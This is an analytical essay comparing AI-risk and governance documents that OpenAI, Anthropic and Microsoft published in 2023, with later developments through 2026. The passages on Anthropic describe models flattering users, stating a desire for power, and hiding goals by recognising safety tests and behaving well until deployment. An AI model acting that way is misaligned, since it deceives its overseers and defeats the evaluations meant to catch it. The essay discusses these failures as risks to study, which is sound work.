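# What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft wrote about catastrophic AI risk in 2023

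## The four documents and the events around them

Between February and May 2023, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published four documents about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what companies and governments should do about them. All three were building, or paying for, the most capable AI systems of the time. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence, or AGI (the February essay). In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two co-founders proposed international controls on even more powerful systems (the May post). Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained why the company expected rapid progress and how it hoped to make AI safe (Core Views). Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023),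 a report with a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith, proposed a programme of regulation (the Blueprint).

### The companies and their ties

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2023 it was a nonprofit-controlled "capped-profit" company, meaning it limited what its investors could earn. Large AI models need a great deal of specialised computing power, which a nonprofit struggles to pay for. Microsoft writes in the Blueprint that this need led to its first investment in OpenAI, in 2019. It invested again in 2021. On 23 January 2023, *OpenAI and Microsoft extend partnership* (OpenAI, 2023) announced a further investment of several billion dollars.

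Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computers as well as money. OpenAI trained all its models on supercomputers running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and under the January agreement Azure remained its only cloud provider. Microsoft had built one of these supercomputers for OpenAI's exclusive use in a data centre west of Des Moines, Iowa. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI work. When it opened in 2020, it ranked among the five most powerful in the world. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and the search engine Bing, and sold other businesses access to them.

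The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-presidents for research and for safety and policy, founded Anthropic, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). When Anthropic (2021) announced that $124 million, its first funding round, it listed GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, among its team's earlier work. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) noted that OpenAI described itself as a "research and deployment" company and Anthropic as a "safety and research" company. Anthropic was by far the smallest of the three companies and reported a staff of around 40 at the time of its second funding round. It trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022, kept it for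 research at first, and had begun to deploy it by March 2023.

Because of these ties, the three companies' opinions are not fully independent, which limits what their agreement can show. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI's success, and Anthropic's founders had formed many of their expectations about AI while working at OpenAI. A difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is perhaps more informative, since people who had worked on the same models had come to different conclusions about what to do next.

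Microsoft committed a total of $13 billion to OpenAI, as Lu Hanzhi (2026) reported in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In April 2026 the two companies loosened their exclusive terms so that OpenAI could offer its models on other platforms, and Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic. The financial link between Microsoft and OpenAI has nevertheless grown. In the three months to the end of September 2026, Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI, about 11% of its total, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

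### The sequence of events

All four documents appeared within six months of the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made OpenAI widely known.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 23 January 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft announce a further investment |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches a new version of Bing that uses GPT-4, OpenAI's next model |
| 24 February 2023 | Altman publishes the February essay |
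| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic publishes Core Views |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 under its own name |
| 4 May 2023 | The heads of four AI companies meet US officials at the White House |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee |
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI publishes the May post |
| 25 May 2023 | Microsoft publishes the Blueprint |

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview to collect users' feedback, and called it the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would try the chatbot in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported that it reached a million users within five days.

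The authors also knew about systems that the public did not. Staff at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, began examining GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, so both companies had been working with the model for about half a year when Altman published the February essay. Outside readers knew only ChatGPT and the new Bing, and Microsoft had not yet told Bing's users which model they were talking to.

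The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Altman, Dario Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google among the participants in a May meeting. Officials discussed with them the need for more openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate whether the systems are safe, and protection of the systems against attack. The only recorded commitment was that the executives would "continue engaging with the Administration". Twelve days later, at a Senate hearing, Altman called for the government to license the most capable models (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

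The May post came out six days after the hearing, and the Blueprint nine days after it. Microsoft offered the Blueprint partly as a response to the White House, and endorsed the call for licences that Altman had made at the hearing. Altman's February essay and Anthropic's Core Views came out before the hearing and before any official had asked the three companies together for proposals. This is one reason the May documents deal much more fully with public institutions.

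### Four kinds of text

The February essay is about 1,550 words long and is a chief executive's statement of intent. Altman writes as "we", moves from the near future to the distant one, and writes mostly about what OpenAI wants, believes or hopes. He addresses the public and asks for a "global conversation" about how to govern AI and share its benefits. Specialists also saw the text. *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with AI risk write, contains comments made on a draft that Altman had sent to the person who posted them. Since 28 October 2025 OpenAI has displayed a notice above the essay warning that its description of the company's structure is out of date.

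Core Views is about four times as long, at roughly 6,500 words, and lists the company rather than any person as its author. Anthropic explains why it expects AI to advance quickly, why nobody yet knows how to make very powerful systems behave reliably, and which six lines of research it is pursuing as a result. Some of the numerical reasoning is in footnotes. The company wrote for people already interested in AI safety and for those who might support such research, though a patient general reader can follow most of it.

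The May post is the shortest of the four, at about 830 words. In it, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever offer their "initial thinking" on three ideas, including an international inspection agency, and give each a paragraph. They leave some questions open, such as who would set up the agency and what would happen to a country that refused inspection. Governments and rival developers are the readers who could act on the post.

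Microsoft's Blueprint is a policy report of about 40 pages. After Smith's foreword, Part 1 (pages 9 to 27) presents five proposals for law and public policy, and Part 2 (from page 28) describes how Microsoft supervises its own AI work. GeekWire reported that Smith introduced the report at an event in Washington on the day it was published. The report includes suggestions for an executive order, for federal purchasing rules and for particular agencies, which suit a Washington audience.

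These texts differ so much that the absence of a topic from one of them is weak evidence of disagreement. Core Views proposes no regulator, but its subject is a research programme, so the omission does not show that Anthropic opposed regulation. Similarly, Altman raises bias and job losses in OpenAI's February text, but the May post mentions neither because it covers only systems far more capable than those of the day. An omission is stronger evidence when the topic falls within a text's own subject, and when the text runs to 40 pages rather than 800 words.

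### The basic terms

Altman's February essay defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The May post defines superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Neither definition includes a test for whether a system meets it, and Altman describes the first AGI as just one point on a continuum. Anthropic's Core Views uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". It refers to "transformative AI" and to systems that equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Microsoft's Blueprint calls such models "highly capable". Because newer models are more capable, a frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier today.

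A model of this kind is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, of which GPT-3 had more than 173 billion. Training sets them. In the first stage, a computer works through an enormous amount of text, has the model predict what comes next, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Further stages shape the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI, people first wrote example conversations for ChatGPT to imitate. They then ranked alternative answers from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict such rankings. The second model's scores served as the reward for further adjustments to ChatGPT. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

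Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several of Anthropic's founders had helped establish "scaling laws", which describe how models improve in a regular way as their size, data and training compute grow. Core Views attributes most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to a roughly 250-fold increase in compute. Compute also matters to regulators because they can hope to measure it. Altman wants major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale, and OpenAI's May post, "Governance of superintelligence", suggests tracking compute internationally. Microsoft would use compute as a first threshold for deciding which models need a licence, but concedes that the measure is imperfect because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute.

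Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Anthropic explains why this is difficult by comparing it to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People who supervise a system more competent than themselves would be in the novice's position, and might not notice that it was working towards the wrong goal. Misuse is a separate danger, because a system that does what its user intends can still cause great harm if the user intends harm.

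A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger. An existential risk, the gravest kind, threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A faulty AI system that shut down a country's electricity grid for weeks could cause a catastrophe, but humanity would survive and could recover. The distinction affects policy because a society cannot count on being able to learn from an existential disaster, as it can from a lesser one.

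### Three questions for every text

The same three questions apply to all four documents, whatever their genre. What danger does the author claim, and how likely and how near does the author say it is? What institution does the author propose for dealing with it? What does the document require its author to do?

Small differences of wording determine whether a statement is a commitment. The Blueprint says Microsoft "will release an annual transparency report", and anyone can check a year later whether the report exists. Core Views says Anthropic "plans" to make commitments about when it will develop more capable models, but does not yet make them. Altman's February essay says it is "important that efforts like ours submit to independent audits", which is an opinion about good conduct, so OpenAI could leave a model unaudited without breaking its word.

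## OpenAI's position: release AI in steps now, accept outside limits later

Together, OpenAI's February essay and May post describe a two-stage policy in which companies release the models they have now and learn from the results, and outside bodies later restrict much stronger models.

### The argument for releasing in steps

Altman begins the February essay with the benefits of AGI, which he expects to increase abundance, speed up the economy and help people make scientific discoveries that are now out of reach. He also expects a serious risk of misuse, accidents and social disruption. Because the benefits are so great, he concludes that it is neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI permanently. This rules out a permanent ban but not a pause. The benefits support only the claim that stopping is undesirable, since a technology can be worth having and still be possible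 to stop. Altman doesn't give reasons why stopping would be impossible until May.

Altman also argues that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one. He expects powerful AI to make the world change faster. If it arrives in increments, people can see for themselves what it does well and badly, governments can pass regulation, and the economy can adapt. People can also work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

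Altman then argues that theory is a poor guide, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong and what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice. A footnote in the Alignment Forum copy of the essay, *Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond*, gives two of OpenAI's own mistakes as examples. The company had not expected the scale of models to matter as much as it did, and had to replace its nonprofit structure when it found out how much money scale required. It had also planned to release everything it made, but later decided that this was wrong and that it should look for safe ways to share access instead.

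Altman derives iterative deployment from these premises. OpenAI releases a system, observes how people use and abuse it, corrects what it can, and then releases a stronger one. He fears the alternative, in which a laboratory works in private until it has something extremely powerful and then has "one shot to get it right". A company can usually repair a fault in a chatbot in the next version, but it may not get that chance with a system that already runs much of an economy.

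Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published a draft of this passage beside the final version in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. In the draft, releasing weaker systems would "avoid" a one-shot scenario. Soares objected that it would not help with the one-shot problems he foresaw, and in the published essay it would only "minimize" such scenarios. Altman concedes that some may remain, but he does not say which ones or how OpenAI would handle them.

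He also has reasons besides safety for releasing models. He thinks more use of AI will generally do good, and that wide access will spread power and bring in new ideas. An outsider therefore cannot infer from a release that OpenAI judged it the safest course.

### Why OpenAI preferred AGI to come soon

The essay's other footnote contains its only argument about timing. Altman first lists some "gifts", developments that had made the problem look easier than OpenAI once expected. Building AGI seemed to need so much computing power that the world would know who was doing it. Language models could learn from people's preferences. AGI also seemed less likely than before to emerge from competing agents whose evolution nobody could properly observe.

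He then writes that AGI could arrive soon or late, and that the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful systems could be slow or fast. He says many people at OpenAI think the safest combination is an early arrival and a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff gives researchers time to solve safety problems by experiment. He suggests that an early arrival makes it easier for developers to coordinate and leaves less of a "compute overhang".

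An overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. One reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the essay wrote that if everyone stopped work on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Many groups could then build it at once, and whoever had a large data centre could scale it up very quickly. Another reader replied that an early AGI would also leave an overhang, because developers would have spent far less on computing than they could.

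Even on Altman's terms, hurrying makes sense only if an early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that examines this reasoning, grants that a late arrival with a slow takeoff would be better in the abstract, since the world would have just as long during the takeoff and longer before it. The case for hurrying is also stronger if the present leaders would coordinate better than the companies or states that might replace them. Altman offers no evidence on either point. When he later sought money for chip manufacturing, one commenter on LessWrong pointed out that more chips mean more available compute, which is an odd goal for someone worried about an overhang.

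### Safety work on the most capable models

Altman calls it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately. As evidence, he says only that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and he does not identify that work. If he is right, a laboratory that stopped improving its models would also lose some of its ability to make them safe.

Soares agreed that safety and capability work are often connected but thought that capability was far ahead. He told Altman that if capability research stopped that day, there would still be many years of alignment research to do on the existing models. The published essay adds a sentence to the draft: "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". This is a substantive qualification because it implies that doing safety work alongside capability work is not enough for safety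 to keep pace. But Altman proposes no way to measure either kind of progress, so nobody could tell whether OpenAI was meeting the standard.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and Altman's research plan addresses this limit. In the short term, he wants AI to help people evaluate the output of more complex models and monitor complex systems, and in the longer term, to help invent new alignment techniques.

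The draft also referred to an earlier OpenAI post, "Our approach to alignment research", but Altman deleted that sentence after Soares commented that the approach would fail unless the early systems were already very well aligned. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, described the approach as a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", though he also praised OpenAI for publishing a plan at all. By March 2025 OpenAI had some evidence for the short-term part of the approach. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* reported that critiques written by AI helped people notice flaws in a model's output, but described the larger hope, that greater intelligence can help align a superintelligence, as "not yet proven".

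### When OpenAI would act differently

Altman says OpenAI is becoming more cautious as its systems approach AGI, and that although some people in the field think the risks are fictitious, the company will "operate as if these risks are existential". His essay also gives several conditions under which developers, or OpenAI alone, should depart from continuous release.

| Condition | What should happen | Who would judge |
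|---|---|---|
| The balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifts | OpenAI significantly changes its plans for continuous deployment | OpenAI, by implication |
| A developer is about to release a new system | It submits to an independent audit | An auditor whom Altman does not identify |
| An unspecified later point arrives | An independent reviewer examines a future system before training starts | Unstated |
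| An unspecified later point arrives | The most advanced developers limit the growth of compute for new models | Those developers, by agreement |
| Development reaches a "critical juncture" | AGI developers slow down together | Unstated, though developers would have to agree |
| A training run or model fails a public standard | The developer stops the run, withholds the model or withdraws it | Whoever writes and applies the standard, which Altman leaves open |

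Altman states what OpenAI itself would do only in the first row. In the other rows, he writes that a step is important, may be important or will likely be important. The harms he mentions in the first row are empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. He gives no measure for any of them and does not say how much harm would prompt OpenAI to act.

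Altman narrowed this condition before publication. In the draft, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" if the balance shifted. Soares found that too vague and asked for more detail, and Altman added "around continuous deployment". The sentence is now clearer but covers only release, so OpenAI could keep a dangerous model from the public and continue training its successor while still acting as the essay describes.

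The clearest check in the essay is internal. Altman writes that OpenAI's nonprofit governs the company and can override any for-profit interest, and can even cancel what the company owes its shareholders if safety requires it. He also cites a clause in OpenAI's charter about helping other organisations to advance safety, rather than racing them, in the late stages of AGI development. He does not say how anyone would recognise a late stage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, later set out who makes such judgements day to day. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

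### What the May post adds

Three months later, Altman and his co-authors thought it "conceivable" that within ten years, by May 2033, AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of 2023. This is a weak claim about probability, since many unlikely things are conceivable, but its ten-year period is more definite than the February footnote, in which AGI could come soon or far in the future.

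OpenAI offers three starting points for managing superintelligence. The first is coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability at the frontier grows each year. The second is an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects states' civilian nuclear activities. It would have power over any effort above a certain level of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict deployment. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of the rules it would be likely to set, and individual countries could then put them into law. The third is the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which OpenAI calls an open research question.

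They think the authority should deal with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They also think companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences, audits or similar burdens. They give no figure for the threshold, but they indicate that the models of 2023 were below it. The risks of "today's systems", they write, seem comparable to those of other internet technologies, and society's likely ways of dealing with them seem adequate. Those systems included GPT-4, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, so the strict rules would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling.

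A reasonable argument for a high threshold is that inspectors who didn't have to check thousands of ordinary chatbots would have more time for the few projects that might threaten everyone. OpenAI says it does not want to "water down" the focus on those projects. But a high threshold also suits a company that already has products on the market, and because OpenAI gives no number, a reader cannot tell how much of the exemption the argument about focus would justify.

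OpenAI then gives two reasons to build superintelligence despite the danger. First, it believes superintelligence will lead to a much better world, and it points to early examples in education and creative work. Second, it argues that stopping would be risky and difficult because the rewards are enormous, the cost of building falls every year, the number of builders is growing quickly, and superintelligence is part of the path technology is already on. OpenAI says that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

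### Tensions between and within the texts

The two texts differ most over whether society can learn as it goes. In February, Altman proposes releasing a system, seeing what happens and adapting. In May, he and his co-authors write that because the risk may be existential, "we can't just be reactive", and they compare superintelligence to nuclear energy and synthetic biology. The two approaches are compatible if iterative deployment is for weaker systems and advance controls are for stronger ones. Someone would then have to know when to switch, and Altman and his co-authors do not explain how lessons from weaker systems would show when that is.

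The February essay already contains this difficulty. Altman values a gradual transition because it gives society time. But he also expects that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that starts slowly will go "pretty quickly in the final stages". Society would then have the least time to learn when mistakes were most dangerous. He proposes that developers slow down together at critical junctures, so the safety of gradual release depends on an agreement that did not yet exist.

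The argument about surveillance is also hard to reconcile with the proposed authority. The authors hope that inspectors could find large AI projects by tracking compute and energy use. If this works well enough to regulate those projects, governments could presumably use the same information to halt them. The authors could answer that a permanent ban is much harder to enforce than a limit at the frontier. As costs fall, a ban would have to reach ever smaller projects, whereas inspectors of the frontier could concentrate on the largest data centres. That is a sound reason to prefer regulation to a permanent ban, but not to a temporary halt to the largest training runs, which would need little more surveillance than the authority itself.

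Altman had also said in February that it was fortunate AGI would need huge amounts of compute, because the world would then know who was building it. By May, OpenAI was basing its argument on falling costs and a rapidly growing number of builders. The longer that trend continues, the harder it becomes to identify and track the builders.

A smaller discrepancy concerns audits. In February, Altman wrote that it was important for efforts like OpenAI's to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In May, OpenAI listed audits among the "burdensome mechanisms" that should not apply to weaker models. The statements are compatible if OpenAI meant to accept audits voluntarily while opposing a legal requirement, but OpenAI did not draw that distinction.

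Neither text settles who should make the final decisions. Altman wants public consultation on major decisions, and "Governance of superintelligence" says people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems. It admits that OpenAI does not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, so for now the company that builds a model decides whether to release it.

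### How OpenAI restated the policy in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI presented iterative deployment as the result of a change of mind. It had once imagined AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Altman had written almost the same thing in February 2023, but OpenAI now drew a stronger conclusion. It argued that if progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI qualified this argument by adding that lessons from earlier models are useful for future ones but not definitive.

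OpenAI used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of its old thinking. It had at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, and it now described this as caution out of proportion to the model's power. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, whom the May post had thanked for his help, disputed this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed this given what they knew at the time. Fortune (2025) reported his broader complaint that the new text inclined the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

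The text partly supports Brundage. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would change its plans if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. In 2025 it wrote that if a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, it would "work hard" to reduce them so people could still have the benefits. Meanwhile, it might keep the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release things the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. These are more practical options than the February essay contains, but in all of them OpenAI assumes that the model's benefits will eventually reach the public in some form.

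In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) moved partly back towards Brundage's account. He still called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but now said that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Under "resilience", he extended the idea from companies learning about their models to society preparing for them. If a model could help someone create a new pathogen, for example, society would need defences that work against any pathogen. As models became better at hacking, defenders would have to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Altman wrote that this was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that there would be periods when it needed to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". As in 2023, he did not say who would declare such a period or end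 it. He favoured caution under uncertainty, with looser constraints as evidence accumulated.

OpenAI's exemption for weaker models also changed. *AI progress and recommendations* (OpenAI, November 2025) called for minimal new regulatory burdens on most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of "today's technology". It noted that AI could by then outperform the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions. OpenAI had thus raised the level of capability it considered safe to leave largely alone as its models improved. In September 2026, its head of global affairs instead asked for mandatory national safety rules for the few laboratories developing the most capable systems (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This proposal still exempted startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. Unlike the May 2023 proposal, it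 would cover OpenAI's own current models.

By that time OpenAI had also recognised that a model could cause harm before anyone outside the company had used it, a danger that iterative deployment does not address. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing, and that the company had temporarily slowed its work to strengthen its safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This partly answers Altman's 2023 suggestion that review before training might one day be important, but it asks for less than independent review because a developer can write its own documentation.

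On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman returned to the idea of limiting frontier AI capability, proposing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to restrict how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The May post had suggested a limit on the speed of progress, whereas this proposal sets successive levels, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not.

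## Anthropic's position: study frontier models to learn how dangerous they are

OpenAI planned to learn about the risks of AI largely by releasing models and watching how people used them. In Core Views, Anthropic puts more weight on experiments in the lab. The company argues that very capable AI may arrive within about a decade, that nobody knows how hard it will be to make such systems safe, and that researchers can find out only by working with models at or near the frontier.

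### The argument from scaling

In the mid-2010s, some of the people who later joined Anthropic noticed that larger AI systems were consistently better, and suspected that total training compute mattered most. Anthropic says the compute used to train the largest models was then growing tenfold a year, or doubling about every three and a half months. That is roughly seven times as fast as Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

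Several of Anthropic's future founders made this idea precise in 2019 with their scaling laws. These are usually power laws, meaning that each time developers multiply compute by a given factor, the model's error in predicting text falls by a fixed proportion. For example, if ten times the compute removed a tenth of the error, a hundred times the compute would leave 81% of the original error, and a thousand times would leave about 73%. The error falls regularly, but each further reduction takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

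Researchers cannot tell from a lower prediction error which skills a model will have. In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's text, one reader cited the company's research, in which models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until a slightly larger one got about 80% right. Anthropic could therefore forecast general improvement much more confidently than particular abilities, including dangerous ones.

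The numerical forecast is in a footnote, and its steps differ a good deal in how firmly they rest on measurement.

| Step | Anthropic's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 250 times more compute | Best estimate, with no workings given |
| GPT-3 to the best models of 2023 | About 50 times more | A guess, in Anthropic's own word |
| 2023 to 2028 | About 1,000 times more | Trends in spending and in the cost of compute |
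| From more compute to better models | A larger jump than from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Scaling laws that held for past models |
| From better models to human level at most tasks | None | The intuition of staff who knew the models well |
| Broadly human-level AI within a decade | "greater than 10% likelihood" | A judgement drawing on all the other steps |

A thousandfold increase over five years is roughly fourfold a year. This is a conservative estimate compared with the earlier trend, which would have given a factor of 100,000. Combined with the guessed factor of 50, it implies that the largest models of 2028 would use about 50,000 times as much compute as GPT-3.

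The weakest step in the argument is from better models to human-level ones. Scaling laws can be used to project a model's prediction error, but no law relates that error to human ability. Anthropic's staff had seen what a 250-fold increase in compute did and tried to imagine the effect of a bigger one. The company says most of its internal disagreement was about this extrapolation and much less about the compute figures.

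The estimate is conservative in two other ways. It leaves out improvements in algorithms, although Anthropic writes in another footnote that these are faster than Moore's law and that forecasters should multiply them by the growth in spending and hardware. Even at the pace of Moore's law, five years of better algorithms would be equivalent to having nearly six times as much compute. The 10% is also a minimum that Anthropic thinks publicly available facts support. In the main text, the company says its staff tend to think the whole picture of rapid progress is "more likely than not", but admits that their work may bias them.

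Anthropic also writes that in 2019 it saw several possible "walls" that might stop progress, including logical reasoning, long-term memory and multimodality, the ability to handle images and other material besides text. By 2023 it believed that reasoning and multimodality were no longer barriers. Training still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so developers could spend more, and AI was beginning to speed up AI research by helping programmers. These points make a sudden halt less likely, but they do not establish when AI will reach human level. But Anthropic was arguing that companies and governments should prepare, and that argument needed only a modest probability.

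### Two sources of danger

The first danger Anthropic describes is technical. It uses a comparison with chess to argue that people might not notice harmful goals in a system more competent than they are until it acted on them. Developers had already seen models give toxic, biased or dishonest answers, flatter their users and state a desire for power. Anthropic warns against assuming that the remedies for these faults will work on later systems, since some problems may appear only when a system understands its own situation or can deceive people.

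The second danger is that rapid AI progress could disrupt employment, the economy and the balance of power within and between countries. Companies or states in a race might then deploy systems they had little reason to trust. Anthropic expects the two dangers to compound, since disruption and competition would make it harder to build AI carefully. An innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting could also cause a catastrophe, even without a scheming AI.

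### Why the research needs frontier models

Anthropic says a major reason it exists is to do safety research on frontier systems. It believes that many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also require capable models. For example, two models cannot usefully debate a question if neither can build an argument. Researchers also need to know how each method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them will provide convincing evidence.

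An outside laboratory with ordinary customer access could not do all of this work, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require access to a model's parameters. Anthropic concludes that it must develop models itself. It adds that a safety-minded organisation needs practice in quickly applying new research to real systems.

These reasons support working close to the frontier more than leading it. A method that needs a large model does not necessarily need the largest, and Anthropic's stated fear is of falling "far behind". It cites as an example of restraint its decision to delay deploying Claude until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It acknowledges that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, the objection its critics pressed hardest. The commitments it planned in response became its Responsible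 Scaling Policy.

### Three scenarios

Anthropic does not claim to know how difficult alignment is. It divides the range from very easy to impossible into three scenarios.

In an optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. The main remaining risks would be misuse, toxic output, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic's safety research would then matter less, and the company might help policymakers with these problems instead.

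In an intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for dangers, develop safe ways to train powerful models and try to get other developers to adopt those methods. It expects its work to make the most difference in this scenario. At the easier end, improving methods such as Constitutional AI might be enough, and at the harder end interpretability would be the most promising approach.

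In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, nobody can control or choose the values of a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should develop one. Anthropic would then collect evidence that safety methods fail and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In what it calls a near-pessimistic scenario, the response could be to halt AI progress while researchers concentrate on safety.

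Core Views attaches no probabilities to these scenarios. When asked about this on LessWrong, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who works on interpretability, declined to give an official distribution. He thought that views in the company averaged out to something like a uniform prior, with equal weight on every possibility, because there was almost no evidence either way. He added that a chance of about a third for the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying". That figure comes from dividing the range into three, and a finer division would have given a different number, so his answer is better read as an admission of ignorance than as an estimate.

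### Acting under the assumption of danger

Anthropic says signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, so it should "act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" until it has enough evidence to the contrary.

The words "may be" make this rule much weaker, because a company that assumes only that it may be in a pessimistic scenario can continue building, as long as it keeps looking for danger and distrusts reassuring results. If it had to assume that it was in one, it would have to stop, since by Anthropic's definition nobody should build very advanced AI in that case. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who think a system is safe, but Anthropic does not define sufficient evidence or say who would judge it. Olah was stricter on LessWrong, writing that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against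 the pessimistic scenario.

Another reader there complained that such wide uncertainty lets Anthropic justify building larger models whatever the objection. If alignment is easy, larger models do little harm, and if it is impossible, Anthropic needs them to prove the danger. No scenario by itself gives the company a reason to stop before it has built those models. Anthropic could answer this complaint by stating in advance which experimental results would make it stop, but Core Views doesn't list any.

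Evidence is also hard to obtain because, as Anthropic warns, the worst scenarios may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A model with hidden goals may pass the same safety tests as a well-aligned one by recognising them and behaving well until it is deployed.

Researchers learn little by adding more tests that a deceptive model can also pass. Suppose they think a model is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, and that a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and a deceptive one 95% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model is safe only from 50% to 51%. If half of all deceptive models failed the test instead, a pass would raise it to about 66%.

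### The research portfolio

Anthropic spreads its research across the scenarios. Its work on "alignment capabilities" develops methods for making models safer, and its work on "alignment science" looks for flaws in those methods. Anthropic also does capabilities research, which it generally does not publish, to produce the models that both kinds of work need. Most of its argument concerns three of its six lines of safety research.

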